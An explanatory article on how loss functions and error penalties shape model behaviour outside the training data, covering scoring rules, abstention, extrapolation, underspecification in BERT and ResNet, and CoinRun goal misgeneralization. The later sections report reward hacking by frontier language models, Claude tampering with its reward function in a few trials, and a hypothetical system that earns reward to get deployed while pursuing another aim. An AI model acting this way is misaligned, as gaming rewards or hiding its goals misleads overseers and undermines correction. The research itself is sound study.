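# How Loss Functions and Error Penalties Shape What Models Do Outside Their Training Data

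## What a loss function specifies, and what it leaves open

A loss function is a formula that compares a model's output with the correct answer and returns an error score. Training a neural network means adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until the average score over a large set of examples is about as low as the procedure can get it. The people who build the model choose the formula, and their choice determines how heavily each kind of mistake is penalized and which output is best when the answer can't be known for certain. It is much less obvious how far that choice determines what the model does on inputs unlike any of its examples, such as a scan from a hospital with different equipment or a heatwave hotter than any on record.

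### Training as minimising an average

Write x for an input, y for the correct answer and f(x) for the model's output. With N examples and a loss L, training looks for the parameters that minimise

(1/N) × [L(f(x₁), y₁) + L(f(x₂), y₂) + … + L(f(x_N), y_N)].

Training usually uses gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the average loss, then adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce it. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) describes training as minimizing this average, and most supervised learning fits that description. The average includes only the losses on the training examples.

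In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, a program or a person scores it, and training maximizes the average score, called the reward. A reward is a loss with the opposite sign. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard reward for teaching language models to reason as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

A penalty worsens a model's score for one kind of error or behaviour. It can change the score directly, as when a wrong answer loses four points instead of earning none, or it can be a separate term added to the loss or subtracted from the reward, multiplied by a weight that sets how much it matters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives a version common in language-model training, the reward minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of an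 earlier reference model. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference. The training objective is the whole quantity that training optimises, including the loss or reward and any penalties.

The training distribution is the range of inputs the examples come from, together with how often each input occurs. A few inputs are common and many are rare. An out-of-distribution input is one that never occurs in the training distribution, or occurs extremely rarely. Distribution shift means that the cases a model is used on follow a different pattern from the training cases, and Zhao classifies shifts by what stays the same. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answer to any given input does not, as when a hospital replaces its scanners. In a concept shift, the correct answers change, as when a new tax law takes effect. In a subpopulation shift, the same groups appear in different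 proportions.

### The best guess depends on the loss

Suppose five past cases had identical inputs and the outcomes 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10. The model must output one number for all of them. Squared error is the square of the difference between the prediction and the outcome, and absolute error is the size of that difference. A quantile loss, also known as pinball loss, weights errors differently depending on their direction. The 90% version multiplies the size of the error by 0.9 when the prediction is too low and by 0.1 when it is too high. The average loss over the five cases is as follows.

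| Guess | Squared error | Absolute error | 90% quantile loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 16 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 80 | 8 | 0.8 |

Squared error is lowest at 2, the mean, and absolute error is lowest at 0, the median. The quantile loss is lowest at 10, because raising the guess by one unit adds 0.1 for each of the four zeros and subtracts 0.9 for the ten. All three columns use the same data, and further training would not make the answers agree.

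Changing the last outcome from 10 to 100 moves the mean from 2 to 20 and leaves the median at 0. *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (2025) makes the general point about economic data that squaring gives large misses disproportionate weight, so a few extreme quarters can move a squared-error forecast a long way, while pinball loss grows only in proportion to the miss.

A mismatch between the loss and the purpose can make a good forecaster look bad. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 daily prices of a volatile asset and compared three forecasters. A statistician who knew the process that generated the prices forecast the true mean each day, a pessimist always forecast 0.05, and an optimist always forecast 5. The statistician had the lowest squared error, 5.07, against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist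 had a slightly lower absolute error than the statistician, 0.96 against 0.97, because the statistician forecast the mean, whereas the median minimises expected absolute error. When the statistician forecast the median instead, absolute error fell to 0.86. Gneiting also shows that no scoring function has conditional value-at-risk, a popular measure of how bad the worst financial outcomes are, as its unique best forecast.

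### Losses for probabilities

Classifiers and language models usually output probabilities, and the usual loss for them is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. For example, a model might be given blurry photographs that it cannot tell apart, 70% of them cats and 30% dogs. If it assigns "cat" a probability of 0.5 for every photograph, its average loss is 0.69 (with natural logarithms). At 0.9, the average is 0.76, because the loss on each dog photograph is much larger. The minimum is 0.61, at exactly 0.7. Cross-entropy is therefore lowest when the predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies. The first stage of language-model training uses the same loss, with the next piece of text as the correct answer.

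Cross-entropy belongs to a family that statisticians call proper scoring rules. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define the family by one inequality: if outcomes really follow a distribution Q, then forecasting Q must give an expected penalty no higher than forecasting anything else. The rule is strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. Cross-entropy on a single forecast is the logarithmic score, −log p(y), and minimising it is the same thing as maximum likelihood, the workhorse of classical statistics. The other well-known member is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 so that forecasters could not gain by shading their forecasts. For a yes-or-no event it is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 or 0. If the true probability is q, the expected score works out to

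(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second part is out of the forecaster's hands, and honesty makes the first part zero.

Many reasonable-looking scores fail this test. If the true probability is 0.7, the expected value of the absolute error |p − y| is 0.7 − 0.4p, which falls as p rises, so the best forecast is 1 rather than 0.7. Proper rules also penalize confident mistakes differently. The penalty is at most 1 under the Brier score and has no upper limit under the logarithmic score. Waghmare and Ziegel note that two proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data.

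### When wrong answers cost more than silence

Now let the model decline to answer. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points (the error penalty), and abstention, such as "I don't know", earns 0. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

p − λ(1 − p),

which is above zero exactly when p > λ/(1 + λ). With λ at 1 the threshold is 0.5. With λ at 4 it is 0.8, and with λ at 9 it is 0.9. If λ is 0 a guess can never hurt, and that is the situation under the simple right-or-nothing reward: Damani and colleagues point out that it treats abstention and error identically and so encourages overconfident guessing.

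Researchers call this threshold Chow's rule, after work on classifiers from 1970. In *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) assign a loss of 1 to an error, c to abstention, and 0 to a right answer. The best policy is then to answer only if the most likely class has a probability above 1 − c. The two versions agree when c = 1/(1 + λ), so their example of c = 0.2 corresponds to λ = 4. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies the same formula to language models, but starts with the threshold and derives the penalty from it. It proposes picking a confidence threshold t, stating it in the instructions, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. A threshold of 0.8 again gives a deduction of 4.

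Chow's rule needs less information than a proper scoring rule does. Charoenphakdee and colleagues stress that with a threshold of 0.8, the decision is the same whether the true probability p is 0.88 or 0.96. An error penalty therefore doesn't train a model to distinguish those two cases, whereas the Brier score does. Both approaches determine the best response only once p is known, and on a strange input the model may have no good way to estimate p.

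### Equal training loss, different behaviour

Suppose every training input x lies between 0 and 1, and the correct answer is always x. One function returns x everywhere. Another returns x up to 1 and stays at 1 for all larger inputs. They agree on every training example, so their training losses are equal under squared error, absolute error, any quantile loss, and any extra penalty on particular mistakes. At input 3, the first function returns 3 and the second returns 1. A penalty on the function itself, such as on its complexity, could favor one of them, but that choice would come from the penalty and not from the data.

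Real networks split in this way. In *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020) fitted small networks to several curves, including the line y = x, and examined their outputs beyond the training range over 21 runs. Networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, continued in a straight line, while networks built from tanh units, whose response is S-shaped, levelled off to a constant. Ziyin and colleagues also proved that this happens at any fixed depth and width if the input moves far enough out. However, the shape of a single unit does not always predict how the whole network behaves. GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU, flatten on one side only, yet *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports a GELU network whose output diverged on both sides.

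The design of its units means that a ReLU network must eventually become linear, but which line it follows depends on gradient descent. A training procedure's tendency to reach some low-loss solutions rather than others, without being instructed to, is called its implicit bias. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proved that the output of a very wide two-layer ReLU network trained with squared loss approaches a straight line along any direction away from the origin. In the paper's experiments, this happened almost as soon as the inputs left the training range, where straight lines accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the predictions. Whether such a network extrapolates correctly therefore depends on the target function and the training data, even when the loss function stays the same. The network will get most curved functions wrong outside the training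 range, but it can get a linear one right everywhere if the training inputs cover all directions. Errors rose sharply when Xu and colleagues restricted some directions.

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, trained two identical networks on the sine curve between −π and π. One received x as its input, and the other received sin x and cos x. Both had an average error of 0.3% inside that window, but between π and 3π the first network's error was 155.9% and the second's was 0.3%. Supplying sin x to a network that has to predict sin x nearly gives it the answer, yet doing so made no visible difference inside the window. The advantage outside the window also depended on the target being a sine curve. A certain ninth-degree polynomial follows the sine curve to within about 1% on the training window, and if that polynomial had been the target, the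 second network's error outside the window would have been 99.8%.

Could a more careful look at the training data have settled which bet to make? Aguilar and colleagues prove a limit on this. Let two candidate processes differ by a typical amount ε inside the window, let the noise in the data have standard deviation σ, and let there be n examples. Then no test on those examples can identify the true process, whichever of the two it is, with a probability above

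Φ(√n × ε / 2σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Training loss, loss on held-out examples from the same window and cross-validation all count as such tests. With ε at a hundredth of the noise and 100 examples the ceiling is 52%, barely better than a coin. More data raises it. But where two processes agree exactly inside the window, as the functions giving 3 and 1 do, ε is zero and the ceiling stays at 50% however much data arrives.

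Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, call extrapolation ill-posed for this reason and suggest building networks from more varied parts. The effect of their modified network depended on how well its architecture suited the target. It cut the squared error beyond the training range from 1.172 to 0.082 on a sine curve, but raised it from 0.0018 to 0.0076 on a tanh curve.

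Proper scoring rules also leave a model's behaviour outside its training data open. Waghmare and Ziegel give a theorem that minimising the expected value of a strictly proper score recovers the true probabilities of the answers, given the input, but only "almost surely" with respect to the training inputs. Even with infinite data and a perfect optimiser, the model could therefore output anything on inputs that training never produces. A toy example in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) shows why it is hard to say what the right output would be. Two measurements both stay close to zero in training, and only the sign of the first predicts the label, so the loss-minimising rule ignores the second. Suppose the model is then given an input with the values 1 and 1000. With the same training data, a doctor would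 want an alarm if the second measurement were medical, but ignoring it would be correct if it were the temperature on a distant planet.

### The term that training loss does not measure

Theorists write the gap as an extra term. With P for the training distribution and Q for the distribution in use, Zhao puts it as

error under Q = error under P + the change in error from P to Q.

The equation is true by definition, so it guarantees nothing, but it separates what ordinary learning theory covers (how well an average over examples estimates the error under P) from what that theory does not. Zhao then shows that the last term can be uncontrollable. If some set of inputs has probability zero under P and positive probability under Q, there can be two versions of the world that have opposite labels on that set and agree everywhere else. The training data are identical in both, so any learner produces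 the same model in both, and in at least one of them the model is wrong on the set.

Guarantees about error under Q require assumptions about how P and Q are related. For two-class problems, a well-known bound by Shai Ben-David and collaborators, described by Zhao, limits the error under Q to at most the sum of three quantities: the error under P, a measure of how well the family of models can distinguish the two sets of inputs, and the smallest combined error that any one model in the family achieves on both distributions. Lowering the training loss helps reduce the first. Estimating the second requires inputs from Q, and estimating the third also requires the correct answers for those inputs.

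The training loss limits how large a model's average loss can be on inputs that are rare in training, but not on inputs that are absent from it. A group that makes up 1% of the training examples has a 1% weight in the average, so an overall loss of 0.005 still permits an average loss of 0.5 within the group. If the model is then used only on that group, its loss can be up to a hundred times the overall training loss.

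### How a loss might still matter

These results show that models with a low loss can behave in many ways on unfamiliar inputs. The choice of loss can still affect that behaviour, because gradient descent follows the slope of the loss it is given, and a different loss may lead it to a different function. Four ways this could happen seem plausible, though all are hypotheses.

A loss function may influence predictions outside the training data by setting the output that a network falls back on. Kang and colleagues suggest that as inputs become less like the training data, predictions drift towards the optimal constant solution, the single output that would minimise average training loss if the model could not see the input. For the outcomes 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, that constant is 2, 0 or 10 depending on the loss, so a developer could in principle choose a loss that gives a cautious default. However,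 *Exactness at Inference* cites a proof by Hein and colleagues that ReLU networks can become arbitrarily confident far from the data, so this drift cannot be universal.

The loss may also affect which features of the input a network learns to use. Van Amersfoort and colleagues observe that training can drop features that do not improve accuracy, so they added a penalty to keep the model sensitive to changes in its input. On a two-dimensional toy problem, the model's uncertainty was then low near its training data and high elsewhere. The result was much worse without the penalty or with a one-sided version of it. They describe their explanation of why the penalty works as speculative.

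Developers can instead write an assumption about future inputs into the objective. They might minimise the loss on the worst-off group rather than the average loss, which makes sense if future inputs will come from the same groups in different proportions. Zhao warns that this protects only groups present in the training data.

Or they can create unusual inputs and train on those. This adds terms to the sum at points where it had none, so it should have some effect at those points. Whether the effect extends beyond them is an open question in each case.

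To test any of these fairly, an experiment must change the objective, keep the data and architecture fixed, and measure behaviour outside the training distribution. It must also repeat each training run, because networks that differ only in the random numbers used at the start of training can reach the same loss and still give different outputs on unfamiliar inputs. This is called underspecification. A difference in results between two loss functions therefore means little unless it is larger than the difference between runs that use the same loss function.

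## One hundred BERT models and the CoinRun agent

Researchers can test how much a loss function determines a model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs by training the model many times, changing only the random seed, and comparing the resulting models on those inputs.

### A hundred runs with one loss

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, ran this check on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT had already learned general patterns of English from a large collection of text. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned it (trained it further) 100 times on natural language inference, a task in which the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". Every run started from the same copy of BERT and used the same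 loss and the same sentence pairs, from a dataset named MNLI. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting values of the small classifier that turns BERT's output into an answer.

On MNLI pairs held back from training, every model scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The models also agreed on most individual pairs. Of the 9,815 pairs, all 100 models got the same 6,526 right and the same 526 wrong.

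McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a collection of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer that the first sentence implies the second whenever all the words of the second appear in the first. It gives the wrong answer for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with subject and object swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. A model that scores 0% gives the same answer as the shortcut every time, whereas random guessing would score about 50% because HANS accepts only two answers. The table shows five kinds of pair for which the shortcut fails.

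| First sentence | Second sentence | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. | The banker called the tourists. | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. | The athlete saw the judge. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
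| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Across all five kinds of sentence combined, the models' accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. But no model got more than 4% of the passive sentences in the last row right, so the setup that all the runs shared (BERT, the loss and the MNLI data) produced that error every time. With the same setup, accuracy on the other four kinds depended largely on chance.

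McCoy and colleagues suspect that the loss has many local minima, which are parameter settings that no small change can improve, and that nothing in training favors one over another. A later result by Juneja and colleagues, described in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), supports this. They grouped the 100 models by whether a path of low loss connects them, and the groups were essentially the same as when the models were sorted by HANS score. Models that rely on word overlap therefore occupy a separate region of low loss from models that use grammar. McCoy and colleagues propose using models with stronger built-in preferences and training sets that cover more kinds of sentence, neither of which involves a new loss.

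### What an ordinary test set misses

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argue in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that underspecification is common in modern machine learning, and that scores on held-out examples from the training distribution don't reveal it. A system of equations is underspecified in the same sense when it has more unknowns than independent equations, and so has many solutions.

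Their simplest example is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns: β, the rate at which infected people transmit the disease, and D, the number of days they stay infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of about β − 1/D, so the early case counts determine only that difference. An outbreak with β = 0.3 and D = 10 grows at 0.2 per day, and so does one with β = 0.7 and D = 2. But the model predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak of the first outbreak and 4.5% at the peak of the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to early data by minimizing squared error, the forecast depended on gradient descent's starting value of D. Two fits that matched the early data identically could predict peaks orders of magnitude apart.

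For neural networks, they retrained each model with different random seeds and confirmed that the ordinary test scores were nearly equal. They then ran what they call stress tests, which examine a particular behaviour that the ordinary test doesn't measure. One group was 50 image classifiers of a common design, ResNet-50, trained on the ImageNet photo collection. Their average accuracy on ordinary test photos was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the photos, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large.

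In a second stress test, D'Amour and colleagues checked for gender stereotypes in 100 BERT models that rate how similar two sentences are. For many professions, they compared a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking". They measured how closely each model's lean towards "woman" followed the share of women in each profession. That correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, although all the models scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the ordinary test. The models differed in the seeds used for BERT's original training and for fine-tuning, and both affected the results.

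D'Amour and colleagues repeated the HANS experiment with 100 models and found a rank correlation of only 0.07 between MNLI accuracy and HANS accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.27. For HANS accuracy, choosing the model with the best MNLI score would therefore be close to choosing at random. MNLI accuracy was more closely related to accuracy on misspelled sentences, with a correlation of about 0.4. But small differences in ordinary scores may not mean much even for ordinary inputs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned the smaller version of BERT 1,000 times on another language task. The 15% of runs that did best on one held-out set beat the average by just 0.09% on a second.

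Underspecification explains why these models differ from one another, but only part of why they fail. Pixelation lowered the average ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 points, and the standard deviation between runs was 2.4 points, so most of the damage was common to all 50 models. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish such differences between runs from what they call structural failures, where a misleading cue improves predictions on the training distribution and any model that minimises the loss has to use it. Retraining helps separate the two, because a structural failure should appear in every run. However, a failure in every run need not be structural. A training procedure can also consistently favour one of several equally good solutions, as a video-game experiment shows.

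### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. The only reward was 10 points for touching the coin, which also ended the level. The coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

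In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, and the agent learned to get there reliably. Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random reachable positions in new levels. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in the new setting but appears to use them for a goal other than the one it was rewarded for. If the agent had wandered about or got stuck, that would count as a failure of capability.

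An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes hit it by accident. To find out how often, Langosco and colleagues made the coin invisible and counted collisions. The ordinary agent missed the coin somewhat less often than this baseline, so the coin may have attracted it slightly. Two replications suggest that any attraction was weak. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) found nearly identical scores with the coin visible and invisible, averaged over 10 random seeds. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), the standard agent did 3.63% better than a baseline, possibly only because it avoided monsters and lava.

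Langosco and colleagues next trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. When just 2% of levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents went for the coin far more often at test time, and larger shares helped further. Shah and colleagues instead scattered the training coins over the rightmost fifth of each level, and the agent learned to collect coins anywhere in a level.

Small changes to the training data aren't always enough. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. They then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agent did better on fully random mazes, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

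Another maze experiment removed location as a cue. The agent trained with a yellow gem as its goal, then faced a choice between a yellow star and a red gem, and it nearly always went to the star. In the published version, the training object was a yellow diagonal line, and the test offered a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that the two yellows were slightly different shades, so the agent wasn't matching an identical colour. But it's hard to call this choice a mistake, because nothing in training indicated whether the reward was for yellow things or for lines.

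### What a different reward could have changed

Langosco and colleagues changed the levels and kept the reward fixed. A little arithmetic shows what changing the reward could have done instead. Take two equally skilled agents, one that heads for the coin and one that heads for the end of the level. Suppose the coin is somewhere other than the end in a fraction q of the training levels, and that on those levels the second agent hits it by accident with probability h. Now add a penalty of λ points for reaching the end without the coin. The first agent's average advantage per level is

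(10 + λ) × q × (1 − h).

In the original training q was zero, so no agent could reach the end without finding the coin there. The penalty would never have applied, and the advantage was zero for every value of λ. Raising the value of the coin from 10 points to 1,000 would not have distinguished the two agents either. A bonus for each step towards the coin would have made things worse, because each of those steps was also a step towards the end.

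With q at 2% and h at one half, the coin-seeking agent gains an average of 0.1 points per level without a penalty. A penalty of 90 points would raise that to 1 point, the same gain as moving the coin in 20% of the levels. So once the data contain some informative cases, a larger penalty can partly substitute for more of them. This calculation is about average reward, and a real training run might not follow it closely. Changing the reward could also alter which of two equally rewarded behaviours the agent learns, but there is no general reason to expect the change to favour the coin.

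Sometimes the training reward distinguishes the right behaviour from the wrong one only weakly. Shah and colleagues built a small grid world in which an agent earned a point for each apple and lost a point whenever a monster caught it. Shields protected it from monsters but earned nothing. They trained the agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present and collecting shields made sense. In 200-step episodes, the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters had gone. Training on 100-step episodes fixed this. A higher reward for apples might also have helped, since the agent ate some apples in training, but Shah and colleagues did not try it.

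Agents don't always need more reward information to learn the intended goal. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*, a modified agent kept learning on levels where the coin had been moved, and it went for the coin even though it received no reward on those levels.

### Reward as a target the system may miss

Much of the vocabulary for describing the CoinRun agent as having the wrong goal, rather than just a bad habit, comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on some objective represented inside it. Gradient descent is an optimizer in this sense, with the loss or reward as its objective. Hubinger and colleagues point out that it might produce a network that is itself an optimizer,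 with an objective of its own. They call gradient descent's objective the base objective and the network's objective the mesa-objective.

Hubinger and colleagues published an earlier example that resembles the maze with the coloured objects. An agent is rewarded for reaching a door, and every door in training is red, so it earns the same reward whether it learns to reach doors or to reach red things. If the doors are later blue and other objects are red, an agent that learned to reach red things will navigate skilfully to the wrong object. They call such a system pseudo-aligned. The inner alignment problem is their term for the task of closing the gap between the base objective, which is used in training, and the objective the agent learned. Outer alignment is the separate task of choosing a base objective that captures what the designers want. Hubinger and colleagues also note that after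 training, the system's outputs no longer depend on the base objective.

This account explains why a competent failure can be worse than an incompetent one. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still followed it and kept receiving negative rewards, whereas moving at random would have scored about zero.

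The best objection is that the experiments don't show an internal objective. Langosco and colleagues say their results don't demonstrate a learned optimizer, and Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization in a way that doesn't require the model to represent a goal. The CoinRun agent even seems to lack a single objective. It has two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates when the character stood at the end wall, and whether a coin was present made no detectable difference. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the actor went straight through it all 114 times it got there. Training on one reward had produced an actor that moves right and a critic that predicts the most reward at the wall.

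Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, objects to the strategy this framework encourages, which is to write a loss that captures what people want, train a system on it, and make that loss the system's only objective. He argues that each step adds a difficulty or an assumption that developers could do without. CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023) summarizes his argument. Hubinger and colleagues are also cautious about their own assumptions, saying it is unclear whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent objective.

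### Reward as a source of updates

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner starts from what a reward does during training. The essay concerns policy-gradient methods, the family that includes the algorithm behind the CoinRun agent. In the simplest of them, REINFORCE, each update to the network's parameters is

step size × reward × the direction that makes the chosen action more likely.

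The reward is a multiplier in this formula. It strengthens whatever computations led to the action, and the network doesn't have to represent the reward at all. When the CoinRun agent reached the coin, the update made running right and jumping over obstacles more likely in similar scenes. On this view, the reward was never a target, so the agent didn't fail to adopt one. Turner suggests replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater" to avoid implying that the agent must want it.

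Turner disputes the usual argument that training should produce agents that seek reward because it selects for agents that get a lot of it. In Turner's view, training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. If the goal is the only red object, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Shah and colleagues' sphere-following agent, for example, kept following the bot even though its input included its past rewards, so it could observe that it was losing points.

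The two accounts predict the same behaviour for the CoinRun agent, but they differ over whether a more capable system might pursue reward itself. The strongest objection to Turner concerns such systems. Turner accepts that some algorithms are guaranteed to find the behaviour with the highest reward under idealized conditions, but argues that those conditions don't occur in the real world. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, the writer Gwern has replied that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Language models raise a further problem because they learn about rewards and tests from text before reinforcement learning begins. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* reports that recent models often reason about how they are evaluated and then deliberately act against their developers' intentions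 in order to score well.

Turner responded in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, arguing that a model that writes the expected test answers into its code has found an unintended solution to its task, which is different from seeking the reward signal for its own sake. In an Anthropic experiment that gradually encouraged the company's model Claude to tamper with its own reward function, Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Some commenters on the post doubted that the distinction is a natural one. Turner also conceded that the 2022 essay had assumed an agent would learn other motives before it had any concept of reward, which doesn't hold for a language model that already knows the concept when reinforcement learning begins. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022, though still not the default result.

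*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) tries to accommodate both accounts. It proposes that training strengthens any pattern of computation whose behaviour causes that pattern to be strengthened. At least three kinds of system could earn the highest possible training reward: one that seeks reward itself, one that has an unrelated long-term aim and earns reward in order to be deployed, and one with a patchwork of narrower motives that together produce the rewarded behaviour. Because all three earn the same reward, the outcome also depends on what the system learned before reinforcement learning and on whether training favours simple or fast computations. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that the model leaves out how an AI system's motives might change as it reflects on them.

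This complicates the remedy that worked in CoinRun, where moving the coin in some levels broke the link between reward and the end of the level. Training on many different tasks breaks many such links, but high reward remains common to all of them. Turner noted in 2022 that a broad range of tasks might therefore reinforce thinking about reward, while each task reinforced its own narrower habits only in its own setting. A more recent toy model, *Physics of RL*, formalizes the intuition that varied training favours general-purpose patterns such as reward-seeking, provided what the system learns in one environment carries over to the others.

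## Image classifiers: how the loss sets the default answer on unfamiliar inputs

Most of the evidence that a loss function sets a network's fallback output comes from image classifiers, because researchers can easily test them on unfamiliar images, such as pencil sketches, random noise, or house numbers for a network trained only on animals and vehicles. Kang and colleagues tested whether outputs on such images move towards the optimal constant solution, which is the best single output for a model that ignores its input.

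### The optimal constant solution

For squared error, the optimal constant solution is the mean training answer. For cross-entropy, it is the class frequencies in the training data, so ten equally common classes get 10% each. The Gaussian negative log-likelihood trains a network to output both a mean and a variance for a numerical answer, and its optimal constant solution is the mean and variance of all the training answers. For the outcomes 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, that would be a mean of 2 and a variance of 16.

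Kang and colleagues built a task in which this constant is a cautious action. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten equally common classes, and let the network either name a class or abstain. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining earned 0. They trained a network with squared error to predict the reward for each of these eleven options, and it then took the option with the highest prediction. Without seeing the photograph, naming any given class would be right one time in ten, for an average reward of

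0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5.

The optimal constant solution is therefore −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, and a network that outputs it will abstain.

For comparison, they trained a network on the same photographs with cross-entropy and had it name the most probable class. The constant prediction that minimizes its loss is 10% for every class. No training photograph is labeled "abstain," so this network names a class no matter how little it can detect in an image.

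A simplified calculation shows how quickly the two should diverge. Suppose the reward network predicts a reward of 1 for the right class on a clear photograph, and that noise moves all its outputs a fraction s of the way to the constant. Its prediction for that class becomes

(1 − s) × 1 + s × (−3.5) = 1 − 4.5s,

which falls below zero once s passes 2/9. So the network abstains after less than a quarter of the drift. If the cross-entropy network drifts equally far, its probability for the right class falls from 1 to 0.8, and it still names the class.

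When Kang and colleagues added increasing noise to photographs of cars, the reward network's predicted rewards approached the constant, and it abstained more often. They found the same pattern on three other image collections. The cross-entropy networks almost never abstained. Both kinds of network earned similar rewards on ordinary images, but the reward network's advantage grew as the images became less familiar. It beat the cross-entropy network by much more than it fell short of an "oracle", a classifier whose confidence Kang and colleagues had corrected using the unfamiliar images themselves.

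The cross-entropy network was a weak baseline, though, because neither its training nor its decisions took the cost of a mistake into account. Chow's rule would have it abstain whenever its highest probability is below 0.8. In the calculation above, that probability falls to 0.8 at s = 2/9, the same point where the reward network begins to abstain. Real outputs don't change linearly, and a classifier's stated probabilities may be too high, so the rule could work better or worse in practice. Kang and colleagues tried the rule only in the oracle. Their experiment shows that including the cost in the loss can make a network abstain on unfamiliar images, but not that this works better than applying the cost afterwards. They say that better methods for deciding when to abstain probably exist.

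### Eight datasets and three losses

Kang and colleagues tested the drift itself on eight datasets. In some, they created the unfamiliar inputs by adding noise or blur. In others, they used more natural changes. They tested a network trained on photographs with sketches and paintings of the same things, and one trained on skin images from some countries with images from others. For a dataset of Amazon reviews, they used a small relative of BERT. They used cross-entropy for classification, squared error for predicting rewards, and the Gaussian loss for numerical answers such as a person's age.

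To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, the researchers trained a simple model to distinguish its inputs from the training inputs. The unfamiliarity score was the average probability this model gave that the test inputs came from the test set. A score of 0.5 means the model couldn't tell the two sets apart, and 1 means it could do so perfectly. They then measured how far the main network's outputs were from the optimal constant solution. For all three losses, with five training runs each, this distance fell as the score rose.

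Networks trained with the Gaussian loss predicted a larger variance on strange images, as their optimal constant does. This helps rule out the simpler explanation that strange images merely make all of a network's outputs smaller, which would also make a cross-entropy network less confident.

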